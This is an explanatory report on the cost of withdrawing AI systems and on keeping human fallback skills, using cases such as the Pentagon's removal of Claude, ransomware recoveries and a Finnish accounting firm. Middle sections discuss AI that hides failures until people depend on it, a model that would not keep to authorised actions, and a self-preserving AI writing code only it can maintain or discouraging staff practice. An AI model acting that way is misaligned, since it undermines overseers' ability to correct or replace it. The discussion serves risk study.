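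The courts disagreed about whether the department had a good reason to remove Claude. In August a judge in California, Rita Lin, found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude to stop it performing military tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November, according to Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026).

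This dispute affects how much we can infer from the seven months about an emergency. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, Lin concluded that officials had not acted as if they feared sabotage. If she is right, they had little reason to hurry, and they might take much less time to remove a model they believed was dangerous. But the department had willing replacement suppliers and could order its staff to comply, so an organisation without these advantages could take longer.

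### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The supplier of an AI system can switch it off almost immediately. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government apparently believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

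The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day, according to MeriTalk.

Losing the models probably did little damage because they were so new. The consultancy Forrester judged in *Total Recall* that businesses were unlikely to be substantially affected, since most had not yet built Fable 5 into their products. Anthropic wrote that it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, but many of them may hardly have tried it. Anthropic's other models also kept working. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, a blog post by the software vendor Cosmic, describes automated work that moved to another AI, Claude Opus 4.8, during the suspension.

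An order like this works on a model that runs on its developer's computers, but a company cannot switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded. The speed of the shutdown also does not show how customers would cope if they had spent years building their work around the model.

### When ChatGPT was unavailable

None of these cases produced good measurements of how much less people accomplished, but some exist for Italy, where ChatGPT was unavailable for about four weeks in spring 2023 after the data protection authority acted against OpenAI. In a 2023 working paper, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe and estimated that output in Italy fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Use of tools that get around internet blocks rose, so some people evidently went back to ChatGPT.

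The estimated fall of one half is uncertain. A later version of the study, which covered more than 36,000 programmers, found that less experienced ones briefly wrote more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. ChatGPT was only a few months old at the time, so few people could have lost skills by relying on it.

Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that trading in American shares declined during ChatGPT outages. The decline was greater for companies that had just released news, which suggests that some investors put off trading instead of analysing the news themselves or asking another AI. Waiting is sensible when an outage will end within hours, but it would not help if the system were withdrawn permanently.

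### Stopping a model before release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This reason is closer to misalignment than those in the other cases.

No customers had yet built their work around the model, so none had to find a substitute or retrain staff. OpenAI gave up income and perhaps some of its lead over competitors, but the public's rebuild cost R was zero. If the same fault had come to light after two years of use, OpenAI might have faced protests like those that followed the removal of GPT-4o and technical work like that which delayed the removal of Claude. Testing before release can prevent these problems only if the tests reveal the fault.

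### How dependence could protect a misaligned AI

*What Failure Looks Like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, explains how a fault might escape notice until people depended on the system too much to remove it. The essay describes two ways AI could gradually go wrong. In the first, AI becomes very good at improving whatever people can measure, such as reported crime or company profits, while the things they actually care about get worse. People may be growing richer at the same time, so they will disagree about whether anything is wrong.

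In Christiano's second scenario, training produces some systems that seek influence. Such a system has a reason to behave well while people can still replace it, because good behaviour earns it more responsibility. People notice and correct small failures, but this may remove the visible ones and leave those that are better hidden. Christiano worries that society could reach a point where it could not recover if many automated systems failed together. If people had dealt well with the small failures, they might have received no medium-sized warning before that point.

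In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect firms that refuse to let AI guide decisions to fall behind those that accept it. As AI speeds up business, firms need more AI to keep pace, and people lose the skills they would need to take over. Each step looks sensible because it saves time or money. Eventually, shutting the systems down would cut off people's livelihoods, much as shutting down the power grid would today. This is a forecast. Demirer and colleagues found modest gains in finished software, which suggests that most firms are still far from that point.

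Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and four colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no AI sought power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and people have less leverage to demand change. A decision-maker applying the reversion test might then count the savings from AI in full but give little weight to the harm it does to the public, and so decide against reversion even though most people would benefit from it.

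A system could also encourage people to rely on it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model designed to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. There is no evidence that GPT-4o was trying to save itself, but a model trained to please people may win defenders without having that aim. A misaligned AI that did aim to save itself could go further, for example by writing code that only it can easily maintain, or by assuring managers that their staff no longer need to practise.

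The argument therefore holds only if the fault stays hidden while dependence grows. Ordinary software faults have stayed hidden this way, but it is uncertain how often misalignment would. OpenAI's tests caught unwanted behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra before release, which suggests that such faults do not always appear late, but the tests cannot show how many other faults they missed.

### Can another AI take its place?

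When *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that people would lose control in the way it describes if developers could cheaply make each AI do what its designers intend. People could then ask their AI systems whether they were losing influence and what to do about it. An aligned AI could also teach people how to perform a function they are taking back. This is a good answer to the claim that dependence alone leads to disaster, but if the problem is misalignment, people first need to know which AI they can trust.

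Competition among suppliers is another safeguard. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that delegating work does not mean losing control as long as people can still make the decisions and have something to replace the system with. The Pentagon replaced Claude with rival models even though it had built Claude into important work. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

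But rival models may have the same fault, especially if some developers train their models on the output of other developers' models. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures may occur together when institutions share models or infrastructure.

The tax office from earlier can illustrate when this matters. Its AI did 10 million of damage a year, and returning to inspectors cost 20 million once and 4 million a year, for a net gain of 10 million over five years. Suppose that moving to another AI costs only 5 million, but with probability q the new AI has the same fault and the move achieves nothing. The expected gain is

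10 × 5 × (1 − q) − 5 = 45 − 50q million,

so changing supplier is better unless q is above 70%.

If the fault instead does 100 million of damage a year, returning to inspectors gains 460 million and changing supplier gains 495 − 500q million. The two options are then equal when q, the chance of a shared fault, is only 7%. For a minor fault, another AI is usually the sensible replacement, but the more damage a fault does, the more it is worth paying for a fallback that is unlikely to share it.

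The numbers are invented. The office might do better to move to another AI first and rebuild its inspectorate if the fault reappeared, but that plan depends on recognising the fault the second time. If the fault is well hidden in both systems, the office could believe for years that it had solved the problem while more of its remaining inspectors retired.

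## How quickly delegated functions have been taken back

The Pentagon needed seven months to replace Claude, but it gave most of the work to other AI models. Most of the evidence on how long people need to take work back themselves comes from older kinds of automation. Some organisations were close to normal within three weeks, while one accounting firm was still rebuilding its skills after about two years.

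### An accounting firm without its software

A Finnish accounting firm of almost 1,000 people is the closest known case to an office giving up AI. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the firm, under a pseudonym, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) added more interviews.

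Its accountants used a program to manage fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, whose cost a company writes off over several years. In Finland the amount written off in the accounts can differ from the amount reported for tax, and if no one tracks the difference from year to year, it grows into a mismatch that is hard to trace. The program tracked it automatically, filled in a copy of the tax form, and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. It followed fixed rules and rarely made a mistake.

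In 2015 the firm dropped the program because it wanted all its accounting on one system. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to return to spreadsheets. By then they had relied on the program for seven years, according to the 2023 paper, or about ten, according to the earlier one.

Nobody had noticed that the accountants could no longer do the work, and the managers never tested what anyone knew. The program could display an explanation of its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at it. The firm sent one "key user" to outside courses to keep the others informed. One accountant recalled not paying attention at the internal training sessions, on the assumption that the software would handle any new rule.

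The accountants could not tell the managers everything the new system had to do, because they did not know everything the old one did. The firm decided to go without what someone had called a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that allocated the differences between accounting and tax.

Some months after the switch, clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets did not match. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues reported in 2018 that nobody had made the allocations for two years. The key user had been unhappy with the decision to drop the program and had already left.

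The firm had to hire consultants from the supplier it had just abandoned, who traced the missing differences and produced correct tax reports. The accountants opened old client files in an offline version of the program, copied its forms into spreadsheets and worked out how it had reached its figures. They also studied the law and the program's manual, and solved example cases together. Managers made outside courses compulsory and had staff write instructions for their successors. By mid-2017, the accountants' skills were clearly improving, but nobody tested them, so it is unknown whether or when they returned to their earlier level.

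One of the accountants had managed fixed assets by hand before the firm installed the program, and had to relearn the work. Another had joined at about the time of the installation and had never learned to do it by hand.

Working without the program remained expensive even after the staff had relearned the work. One accountant, who had mostly done basic accounting before, now spent most of her time on fixed assets. Her manager said the manual work used up almost the entire profit margin. In the reversion test, the consultants and courses count toward R, and the extra hours count toward c. The firm later tried to automate the repetitive parts again while making sure its staff understood them.

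### Why nobody noticed

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a causal-loop diagram, which shows how several quantities raise or lower one another. The diagram starts with a burdensome task. Accountants can lighten the burden by doing the task attentively, because practice eventually makes it easier, or by relying on the program, which helps at once.

Relying on a program that never seems to fail makes people complacent. They no longer follow what it does, check its results or keep up with the rules. As their skill declines, the task becomes harder to do by hand, so they rely on the program even more. Managers become complacent too. The firm gets more done with the same staff and sees no harm, so nobody enforces the training that would have maintained their skill.

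In Huang and Vishnoi's model, people lose skill because they hand over a growing share of their tasks. This firm, however, had handed over the calculations at the start, and people's attention to them declined afterwards. The accountants remained legally responsible for the reports, but this didn't keep them attentive. Even the program's explanations may have done some harm, since knowing that an explanation was available made people more comfortable going without one.

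This is a plausible account of one firm, but only four of the people interviewed had lost the skill themselves, and they mostly described events from memory. The researchers drew the diagram to fit those interviews, and it still needs to be tested at a different organisation, preferably one that measures skill before withdrawing the software.

### Norsk Hydro's factories

In March 2019 criminals encrypted computers at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with operations in 40 countries, and demanded a ransom. According to Havtil's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, all the company's business areas shared one IT platform, and it shut down its network links and servers to contain the attack. Staff arriving at work had to start manual routines wherever the platform was unavailable.

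The day after the cyber attack on Norsk Hydro became public, Adomaitis and Solsvik (2019) reported in *Nordic metals firm Hydro restoring systems after cyber attack* that the company's smelters in Norway were still running, largely by hand, but that several plants that turn aluminium into components had had to close. Employees improvised with old PCs, fax machines and Post-it notes (BloombergQuint, *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*), and former employees who knew the older processes came back to help (BTW Media, *Norsk Hydro manual recovery became part of the control record*).

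Claims Journal's *Norsk Hydro's Production Near Normal after Cyber Attack* (2019) reported that after 17 days most operations were producing at or near their normal level, but billing and reporting were still delayed. Norsk Hydro's *Annual report 2019* (2020) put the cost of the attack at 650 to 750 million kroner, or about half a percent of the year's revenue. Most business areas had kept production normal, but only with "work-intensive workarounds and manual procedures". The main losses were in the division that makes shaped aluminium products.

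One possible reason for the difference is that a smelter makes much the same metal from one day to the next, while a components plant needs to know what each customer has ordered. If the orders are on a locked computer, a skilled operator with a working machine still doesn't know what to make.

### A hospital system on paper

On 1 May 2021 a ransomware attack struck Scripps Health, which runs hospitals in San Diego. Staff worked on paper for about four weeks, and ambulances took many patients elsewhere. Scripps later put its lost revenue and extra costs at about $113 million.

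Christian Dameff and colleagues (2023) measured the attack's effect on two nearby emergency departments that had not been attacked. Compared with the previous four weeks, the average number of patients rose from 218 to 251 a day, and the median waiting-room time rose from 21 to 31 minutes. The number who left without seeing a doctor rose from 158 to 360, or from about 2.6% to 5.1% of visits. Emergency visits may have been rising anyway as the pandemic eased, so the attack may not account for the whole increase.

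Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay studied ransomware attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 and found that patients already admitted when an attack began were more likely to die in hospital. Among those on Medicare, the public insurance for older people, about 4 in 100 died, compared with about 3 in 100 in normal times. The attacks also disabled laboratory systems, scanners and communications, so the higher death rate doesn't show how well doctors manage when they lose only their electronic records.

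Hospitals could resume a basic service almost at once because they practise for computer failures and their doctors and nurses treat patients every day. But the service was smaller and more dangerous, and at Scripps it depended on other hospitals having working computers and room for more patients.

### Navigating by the stars

The US Navy brought back training in celestial navigation without waiting for a breakdown. Navigators use this method to find a ship's position by measuring the angles of the sun, moon and stars with a sextant. The Naval Academy cut its full course in 1998 and the Navy ended training in the fleet in 2006, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015). Training resumed for ship navigators in 2011 and at the Academy in 2015, mainly because of the growing threat of cyberattacks.

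Much of what the Navy needed still existed. The Naval Academy had kept its sextants, and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching celestial navigation and shared its materials. Later, the captain of the destroyer Benfold found he was too rusty to instruct his own crew, so he asked four visiting midshipmen from the Merchant Marine Academy to work with them, as he recounts in gCaptain's *CELNAV US Merchant Marine Cadets Help Navy Knock Rust Off Sextants*.

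Restoring training in a skill is much easier than restoring the skill across a fleet. The Academy added three hours of celestial navigation to an existing course, according to Arneson's *Charting a New Course* (2015). The Navy's school for surface officers gave 26 hours, including sextant practice, according to Ocean Navigator. Since 2015 the Navy has also required every ship to complete a day's work in celestial navigation every day. But when an instructor asked more than 1,000 students on courses for ship navigators whether they had ever done this work, fewer than half said they had, according to an article republished in the Libertarian Institute's *Back to Basics*.

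A well-prepared crew can take navigation back from electronic equipment. In February 2022 the USS Essex sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles to San Diego in five days without any electrical navigation equipment, and arrived on time. Stanton, who led the voyage as the ship's navigator, and O'Donnell, the Navy's lead navigation instructor, who was also involved, describe it in *Ships must practice celestial navigation* (2025). The crew had planned the attempt, and a second team silently tracked the ship's position in case something went wrong, according to the U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home*. An ordinary crew that lost its electronics without warning would probably do worse.

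### Companies that brought people back

Two companies became well known for reversing their replacement of staff with AI, but both kept the AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, but it also delegated more work to the AI, and by November it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents.

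Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was asking people to work overtime. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and let the staff keep them. It could reverse the decision within weeks because few of the staff had left.

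Customer-service agents are also relatively easy to hire, since many companies employ them and training takes weeks or months. So these two reversals are weak evidence that a company could rehire after ten years, or in a profession that takes a decade to learn.

### Forgetting and relearning

In a 1998 meta-analysis, Winfred Arthur and colleagues measured how fast unused skills fade by combining results from 53 articles in which people learned a task and later tried it again. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person did worse than about 92% of people had just after training.

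People retained physical skills better than mental ones, as did the airline pilots who could still fly by hand but had trouble navigating. In a 1962 experiment by Edwin Fleishman and James Parker, people who had learned a task resembling instrument flying lost little skill after up to two years without practice, and regained most of what they had lost in the first few minutes of practicing again. A tax inspector's skills are mostly mental and would probably fade faster. But most of this research concerns people who had only just learned a task, and someone who has done a job for fifteen years is likely to forget it more slowly.

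What people have forgotten, they usually relearn faster than they first learned it. Hermann Ebbinghaus measured this in 1885 by memorising lists of meaningless syllables and learning them again later. If learning takes time L at first and r the second time, the saving is

S = (L − r)/L.

When Ebbinghaus relearned lists of nonsense syllables after a month, he needed about a fifth less time than he had at first, even when he could recall very little. Meaningful knowledge should last better. If training a new inspector takes ten months and relearning saves 60% of that time (an invented figure), retraining a former inspector takes four months.

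The accounting firm had both kinds of people, but published accounts of its recovery do not compare how quickly each group learned the work. As people who once knew the work retire, the time needed to restore the function rises from r towards L, and it can exceed L if nobody is left to teach the work.

### What separates weeks from years

| Case | How long people had relied on automation | Trigger | Time to a minimum service | Time to full service | What had survived |
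|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | 7 to 10 years | Firm replaced its software | Many months, with consultants | Not shown after about 2 years | Old files, supplier's experts, some experienced staff |
| Celestial navigation | 5 years without fleet training; 17 without the Academy course | Fear of losing GPS | Teaching resumed in 2011 and 2015 | Practice still patchy ten years later | Sextants, textbooks, another academy's teachers |
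| Norsk Hydro | Not recorded | Ransomware | Same day at smelters | 17 days for most production; longer for billing | Machines, operators, retired staff |
| Scripps Health | Not recorded | Ransomware | Same day, with patients diverted | About 4 weeks | Clinical staff, paper procedures, nearby hospitals |
| Klarna | About 1 year | Poor service quality | No interruption | Not attempted | AI assistant, a large pool of workers |
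| Commonwealth Bank | Weeks | Too many calls, union pressure | No interruption | About a month | Nearly all the staff |

The organizations that recovered quickly already had people who could do the work. Norsk Hydro's operators knew their machines, and the bank's staff had not left. The accounting firm had fewer such people than it believed. The head of the unit, who was highly proficient in fixed assets, was surprised to find that her accountants weren't.

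Tools and records help people use what they know. The Ukrainian grid crews needed switches they could reach, and the Navy needed sextants. The accountants could reconstruct a method from old files because the program had followed fixed rules. A modern AI would leave records of thousands of decisions but no rules that a person could copy into a spreadsheet. Even good records can omit something essential, as the Fogbank records omitted the impurity.

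People can also take a function back sooner if they will accept a worse version of it. A skilled navigator with a sextant can find a position to within about a mile and a half, which is enough to cross an ocean but not to enter a harbour in fog. Norsk Hydro could send its bills late. The accounting firm could not accept worse work, because a balance sheet that is nearly right still has to be corrected, and its clients could have faced penalties.

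The most important difference for AI may be whether people expect the automation to return. Norsk Hydro and Scripps had to manage only until their computers worked again, so staff could work long hours and put off whatever was not urgent. Suppose an office can do 60% of its work by hand. After three weeks without its system, it has a backlog of 1.2 weeks' work. If it can handle 10% more work than arrives once the system returns, it catches up in twelve weeks. After a year without the system, the backlog would be almost 21 weeks' work and still growing. So an office that copes well with a three-week outage may still be unable to give up the system permanently.

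The accounting firm knew its old program was not coming back. That made its recovery slower but gave people a reason to learn. During a short outage, nobody sends staff on courses or writes a manual, so the organisation may be no better prepared for the next one.

Six cases are too few to show how much each of these factors contributes, and they are not a random sample. A listed company cannot easily hide a cyberattack that closes its factories, but it can keep quiet about a system it tried and failed to withdraw. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues discovered the accounting firm's trouble by accident, while interviewing its staff about automation in general, and they say managers are reluctant to disclose such losses. Organisations that work out the cost of reverting and decide to accept the fault leave no recovery to study. Easy reversals also go unrecorded, but little was at stake in those cases.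 For functions delegated for years, the recorded recoveries are probably faster than a typical attempt would be.

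## Keeping human competence alive on purpose

The Finnish accounting firm discovered what its staff had forgotten only after it stopped using the software. American regulators want airlines and nuclear plants to find such gaps earlier. Sweden's central bank has prepared shops to take card payments when the network is down.

### Hand flying on ordinary flights

Airline pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing. *Flightpath Management* (2022), a guide from the American aviation regulator, the FAA, advises airlines to encourage more hand-flying. It recommends that pilots, at least periodically, hand-fly the whole departure and arrival, and perhaps an entire flight, with different parts of the automation switched off. The captain decides when to do this after considering the weather, the traffic and the crew's experience. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month,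 unless scientific evidence supports them.

Airlines do not have to follow this advice, but the law requires them to train pilots in certain manoeuvres by hand, including flying without reliable airspeed readings, the problem the crew of Flight 447 faced. Airlines run this training and presumably pay for it, and their own instructors and evaluators assess the pilots.

The FAA cites accident and incident data showing that weak manual skills are dangerous. Those data support practice, but they don't show that this guidance has improved anyone's flying. Leaving the choice to captains keeps practice out of dangerous conditions, though a cautious or tired crew may never choose to practise.

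### Testing reactor operators every year

The rules for American nuclear plants are much stricter. Federal regulations (eCFR) require a licensed operator at a power reactor to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming the job.

Ordinary shifts give nuclear plant operators little practice with rare failures, so they also train in back-to-back cycles of up to two years. In the standard programme, they rehearse a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power every year, and a fault in an automatic control system every two years. They can do this on a simulator that behaves like their plant and has similar controls. A plant may design a different programme if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves it. Operators must pass a practical test every year and a written examination in each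 cycle.

The plant's owner runs the training and the tests, and the NRC checks them. The NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024) tells inspectors to observe operators four times a year in the control room and four times in training or tests. Every two years, at least two inspectors review the whole programme, which normally includes a week at the plant. These inspections take about 82 hours a year at a typical site. If the NRC loses confidence in a plant's tests, it can examine the operators itself.

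From 1987 the NRC examined every operator once during each six-year licence. The NRC's *Renewal of Licenses and Requalification Requirements for Licensed Operators* (1994) reports that the share of operators who passed rose from 83% to 91% by 1991. Ten of the first 79 training programmes the NRC evaluated were unsatisfactory, compared with six of the next 120.

Outside examiners may have pushed plants to train their operators better, or only to prepare them better for exams. The NRC also revised the exam in 1988 to resemble the plants' own training, and that change alone could have raised the pass rate. None of these figures measures how well operators handle a real emergency.

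The NRC stopped examining every operator in 1994 because its examinations largely repeated the plants' own tests. In a 1991 trial, its examiners and the plants' evaluators assessed the same crews separately and agreed. Vermont objected that an NRC examination had exposed an unsatisfactory programme at the Vermont Yankee plant, and Illinois doubted that plants would maintain their standards without independent tests. The NRC replied that its inspections would have found the problems at Vermont Yankee too. A company that wants to keep using AI would have a similar conflict of interest if it tested its own staff, since a bad result would mean paying for more training.

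### Paying in Sweden when the network is down

Swedes mostly pay by card in shops and use little cash, so a break in data links could stop them from buying food. The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, is legally responsible for ensuring that people can pay in a crisis. Its *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025) sets out a plan, agreed with banks, card networks and retailers, to let people buy food, medicine and fuel by card during a disruption of up to seven days.

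A shop's terminal normally contacts the customer's bank to approve a purchase. If it can't, according to the Riksbank's *Offline payments*, the customer inserts the card and enters the PIN, and the chip approves the purchase up to a set limit. The terminal stores the payment and sends it on once the connection returns. Under the plan, shops can accept at least 2,000 kronor per purchase, with the card issuer bearing the risk, and each new card should cover at least a week's essentials for a household.

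The service started on 1 July 2026 with seven card issuers (Riksbank, *Offline card payments*, 2026). Banks, card networks and shops each make their own technical changes. The Riksbank follows up on their progress, but under the agreement they need only "strive to" carry out their part.

Terminals always try to reach the bank first, so customers and cashiers get almost no practice with offline payments. Offline payments can't be contactless, so someone who has forgotten their PIN can't make one. The Riksbank's governor, Erik Thedéen, has urged people to keep both cards and cash and use them regularly, according to Finextra's *Sweden's Riksbank works on offline payments in contingency planning for war outbreak*. The launch shows the companies could agree on a backup, but only a long outage or a realistic exercise could show how well it works.

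Cash needs no data link, but it helps only if shops accept it. In 2025 Thedéen called for a law requiring sellers of essential goods to take cash, according to PaySpace Magazine's *Riksbank prioritises offline payments in contingency planning*. The Riksbank was still promoting cash as a safeguard in March 2026, as Payment Expert's *Sweden warns banks to improve instant payments or face rules* (2026) reported. It is also investigating an offline version of the payment service Swish, according to its *Payments Report 2026* (2026).

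### Proposals for work with AI

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests that a system for dividing work between people and AI should sometimes give people tasks that the AI would do more efficiently. This would reduce output somewhat but help people keep their skills. For junior staff, the system would track what each person can do and assign work slightly beyond it, with the AI helping less as they improved.

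In the tax office, a junior inspector who can check simple returns might receive one with a single foreign account and a half-completed worksheet. After she had handled several of these correctly, the AI would leave out the worksheet. The office should keep its own record of who has practised what, because it may not want the AI to decide how much training to give the people who could replace it.

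In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) considers how universities should test students who use AI. Yao would keep some tasks free of AI, particularly where students need fluency or memory. For other tasks, students could use AI but would have to defend their work orally or apply what they had learned to a new problem in class. At work, Yao would give newcomers hard cases. The arguments are philosophical, and Yao offers no data on whether the methods work.

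The main proposals do have some related evidence, mostly from experiments, models or other fields:

| Measure | Closest evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled work without AI | Simulations in which doing a fifth of tasks unaided slowed the loss of skill but did not prevent most of it | How much practice real staff need |
| Tests without AI | Experiments in which such tests revealed losses that people had not noticed | Whether employers would act on the results |
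| Training posts for juniors | Economic models of how novices learn from experts | Whether juniors in these posts become experts if AI does most of the work |
| Matching tasks to learners | A school trial of an AI tutor that gave hints | Whether it works in a job with deadlines |
| Professional courses | The Naval Academy's revived lessons in celestial navigation | Whether graduates keep the skill |

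Tests without AI are a sensible first step because they take little time and show whether the other measures are needed. If an inspector spends two hours on each of ten old returns once a year, the test takes 20 hours, or a little over 1% of a working year.

### What is worth preserving

An organisation can't keep every skill it once had. Yao points out that most people no longer grind grain or calculate with logarithm tables. To decide whether a human fallback is worth its upkeep, an organisation can estimate five quantities:

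- p is the yearly chance that it will have to withdraw the AI and be unable to replace it with another.
- h is the harm per year while nobody can perform the function properly.
- D is the number of years by which keeping the fallback would shorten that period.
- R is the rebuild cost it would avoid.
- u is the yearly upkeep, including output lost to practice.

The fallback is worth keeping if

p × (h × D + R) > u.

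Compare two functions in the tax office, with invented figures in millions:

| | Judging difficult returns | Writing reminder letters |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of withdrawal (p) | 2% | 10% |
| Yearly harm without the function (h) | 100 | 3 |
| Years saved (D) | 8 | 0.1 |
| Rebuild cost avoided (R) | 40 | 0.2 |
| Expected benefit per year | 16.8 | 0.05 |
| Yearly upkeep (u) | 5 | 0.4 |

The office should maintain its ability to judge difficult returns but not its ability to write reminder letters, even though it is five times as likely to lose the AI that writes the letters as the one that judges the returns. It could train new letter writers in weeks, but training new inspectors would take years.

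Nobody can estimate p precisely, but the office only needs to know whether it is high enough. With these figures, the inspectors are worth keeping if p is above about 0.6%. If p is 0.5%, the full programme costs more than it saves, but a small group of inspectors could still be worthwhile. If the group cost 2 million a year and shortened the gap by five years by training others, the expected benefit would be at least 0.005 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 million.

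It may also be enough to keep people who can recognise a fault, even if they can't do all the work. In Yao's example, a doctor need not calculate every risk score but should notice when one is implausible. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who stop doing the work may also lose the ability to judge it.

Much of the harm from a missing fallback falls on taxpayers, patients or customers, so a firm that considers only its own losses will underestimate h. If it pays for practice while its rivals don't, it will also have higher costs than they do. A rule for the whole industry reduces both problems. Every American nuclear plant has to train and test its operators, so none can save money by dropping the programme.

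### When practice could harm patients

In medicine, patients may get worse care while doctors practise without AI. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients with brain bleeds a year, and its radiologists miss 5% of the bleeds with AI and 8% without it. If they read a tenth of these patients' scans without AI, they will miss about three more bleeds a year. This would be hard to justify to those three patients if there were a safer way to practise.

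Radiologists can practise reading scans without any patient losing the benefit of the AI. They can use old scans with known outcomes, or read each new scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. Urgent cases may not allow even a short delay, so these should go straight to the AI.

Colonoscopy is harder because the doctor must steer the camera while looking for polyps. Recordings can help doctors practice spotting polyps, but not steering the camera. The software could hold back its alerts while the doctor inspects a section of bowel, then mark anything the doctor missed before the camera moves on. This would make the procedure longer, so hospitals would need to test whether the extra time causes problems.

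Limiting practice to easy cases would protect patients but leave doctors unprepared for difficult ones. Aviation has the same problem because captains are supposed to hand-fly only in suitable conditions. Simulators and past cases let people practise the hardest parts of a job without endangering anyone.

### Exercises that lose their value

Crews may skip a required exercise, as many in the Navy seem to do with daily celestial navigation, or go through it for years without learning much. An industry representative told the NRC that plants commonly regrouped operators into special crews for its examinations, so the operators tested together were not always a regular crew.

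The FAA warns that pilots already know many of the exercises they have to fly by hand, so good results may not reflect their underlying skill. It recommends adding unexpected ones, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control.

An office that uses AI could borrow this idea by giving staff unfamiliar cases and having an outsider mark the answers. It could also switch off the AI in one department for a day without warning. Managers would then see whether staff can find the records and equipment they need, and how much work they can get through. But a short outage would reveal little about how the office would cope if it lost the AI permanently.

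Poor test results should lead to more training. Staff who expect punishment may hide their weaknesses, but a test with no consequences soon becomes a formality. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can require reactor operators who fail a test to complete more training before they return to their duties.

### Fallbacks without people

Some functions have no useful human fallback, either because even a skilled person would do far worse than the AI or because people never did them. Nobody could check millions of card payments for fraud as they happen, for example. An organisation that depends on AI for such work needs another kind of backup.

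An organization can keep an older system ready, as American aviation did with its radio beacons. An office, for example, might keep the rule-based program it used before the AI. It would need to update the program when the law changed and regularly run some real cases through it to check that it still worked. An older AI model is a less reliable backup because it may have the same fault as the new one. The supplier may also withdraw it, unless the customer can run its own copy.

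A second supplier helps only if its AI is likely to fail in different ways. Tomašev and colleagues warn that relying on a few underlying models, or on similar safety training methods, can create a single point of failure. Customers can look for shared mistakes by giving both systems the same cases. Suppose each system is wrong on 2% of them. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.04% of cases. If both are wrong on 1%, the second system fails on half of the cases the first gets wrong, so it is a poor backup. This test can find shared mistakes only where someone knows the right answer, and it may miss a fault that appears only in unusual situations.

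An organisation can also plan to provide less. Sweden's offline payments cover essential goods, and spending limits partly replace the checks that banks normally make. Similarly, a tax office without AI might examine only the largest returns and a random sample of the rest. It should decide this in advance, when it has time to work out which checks matter most. If the AI is permanently unavailable, the government could also simplify the tax rules so that inspectors have less to check.
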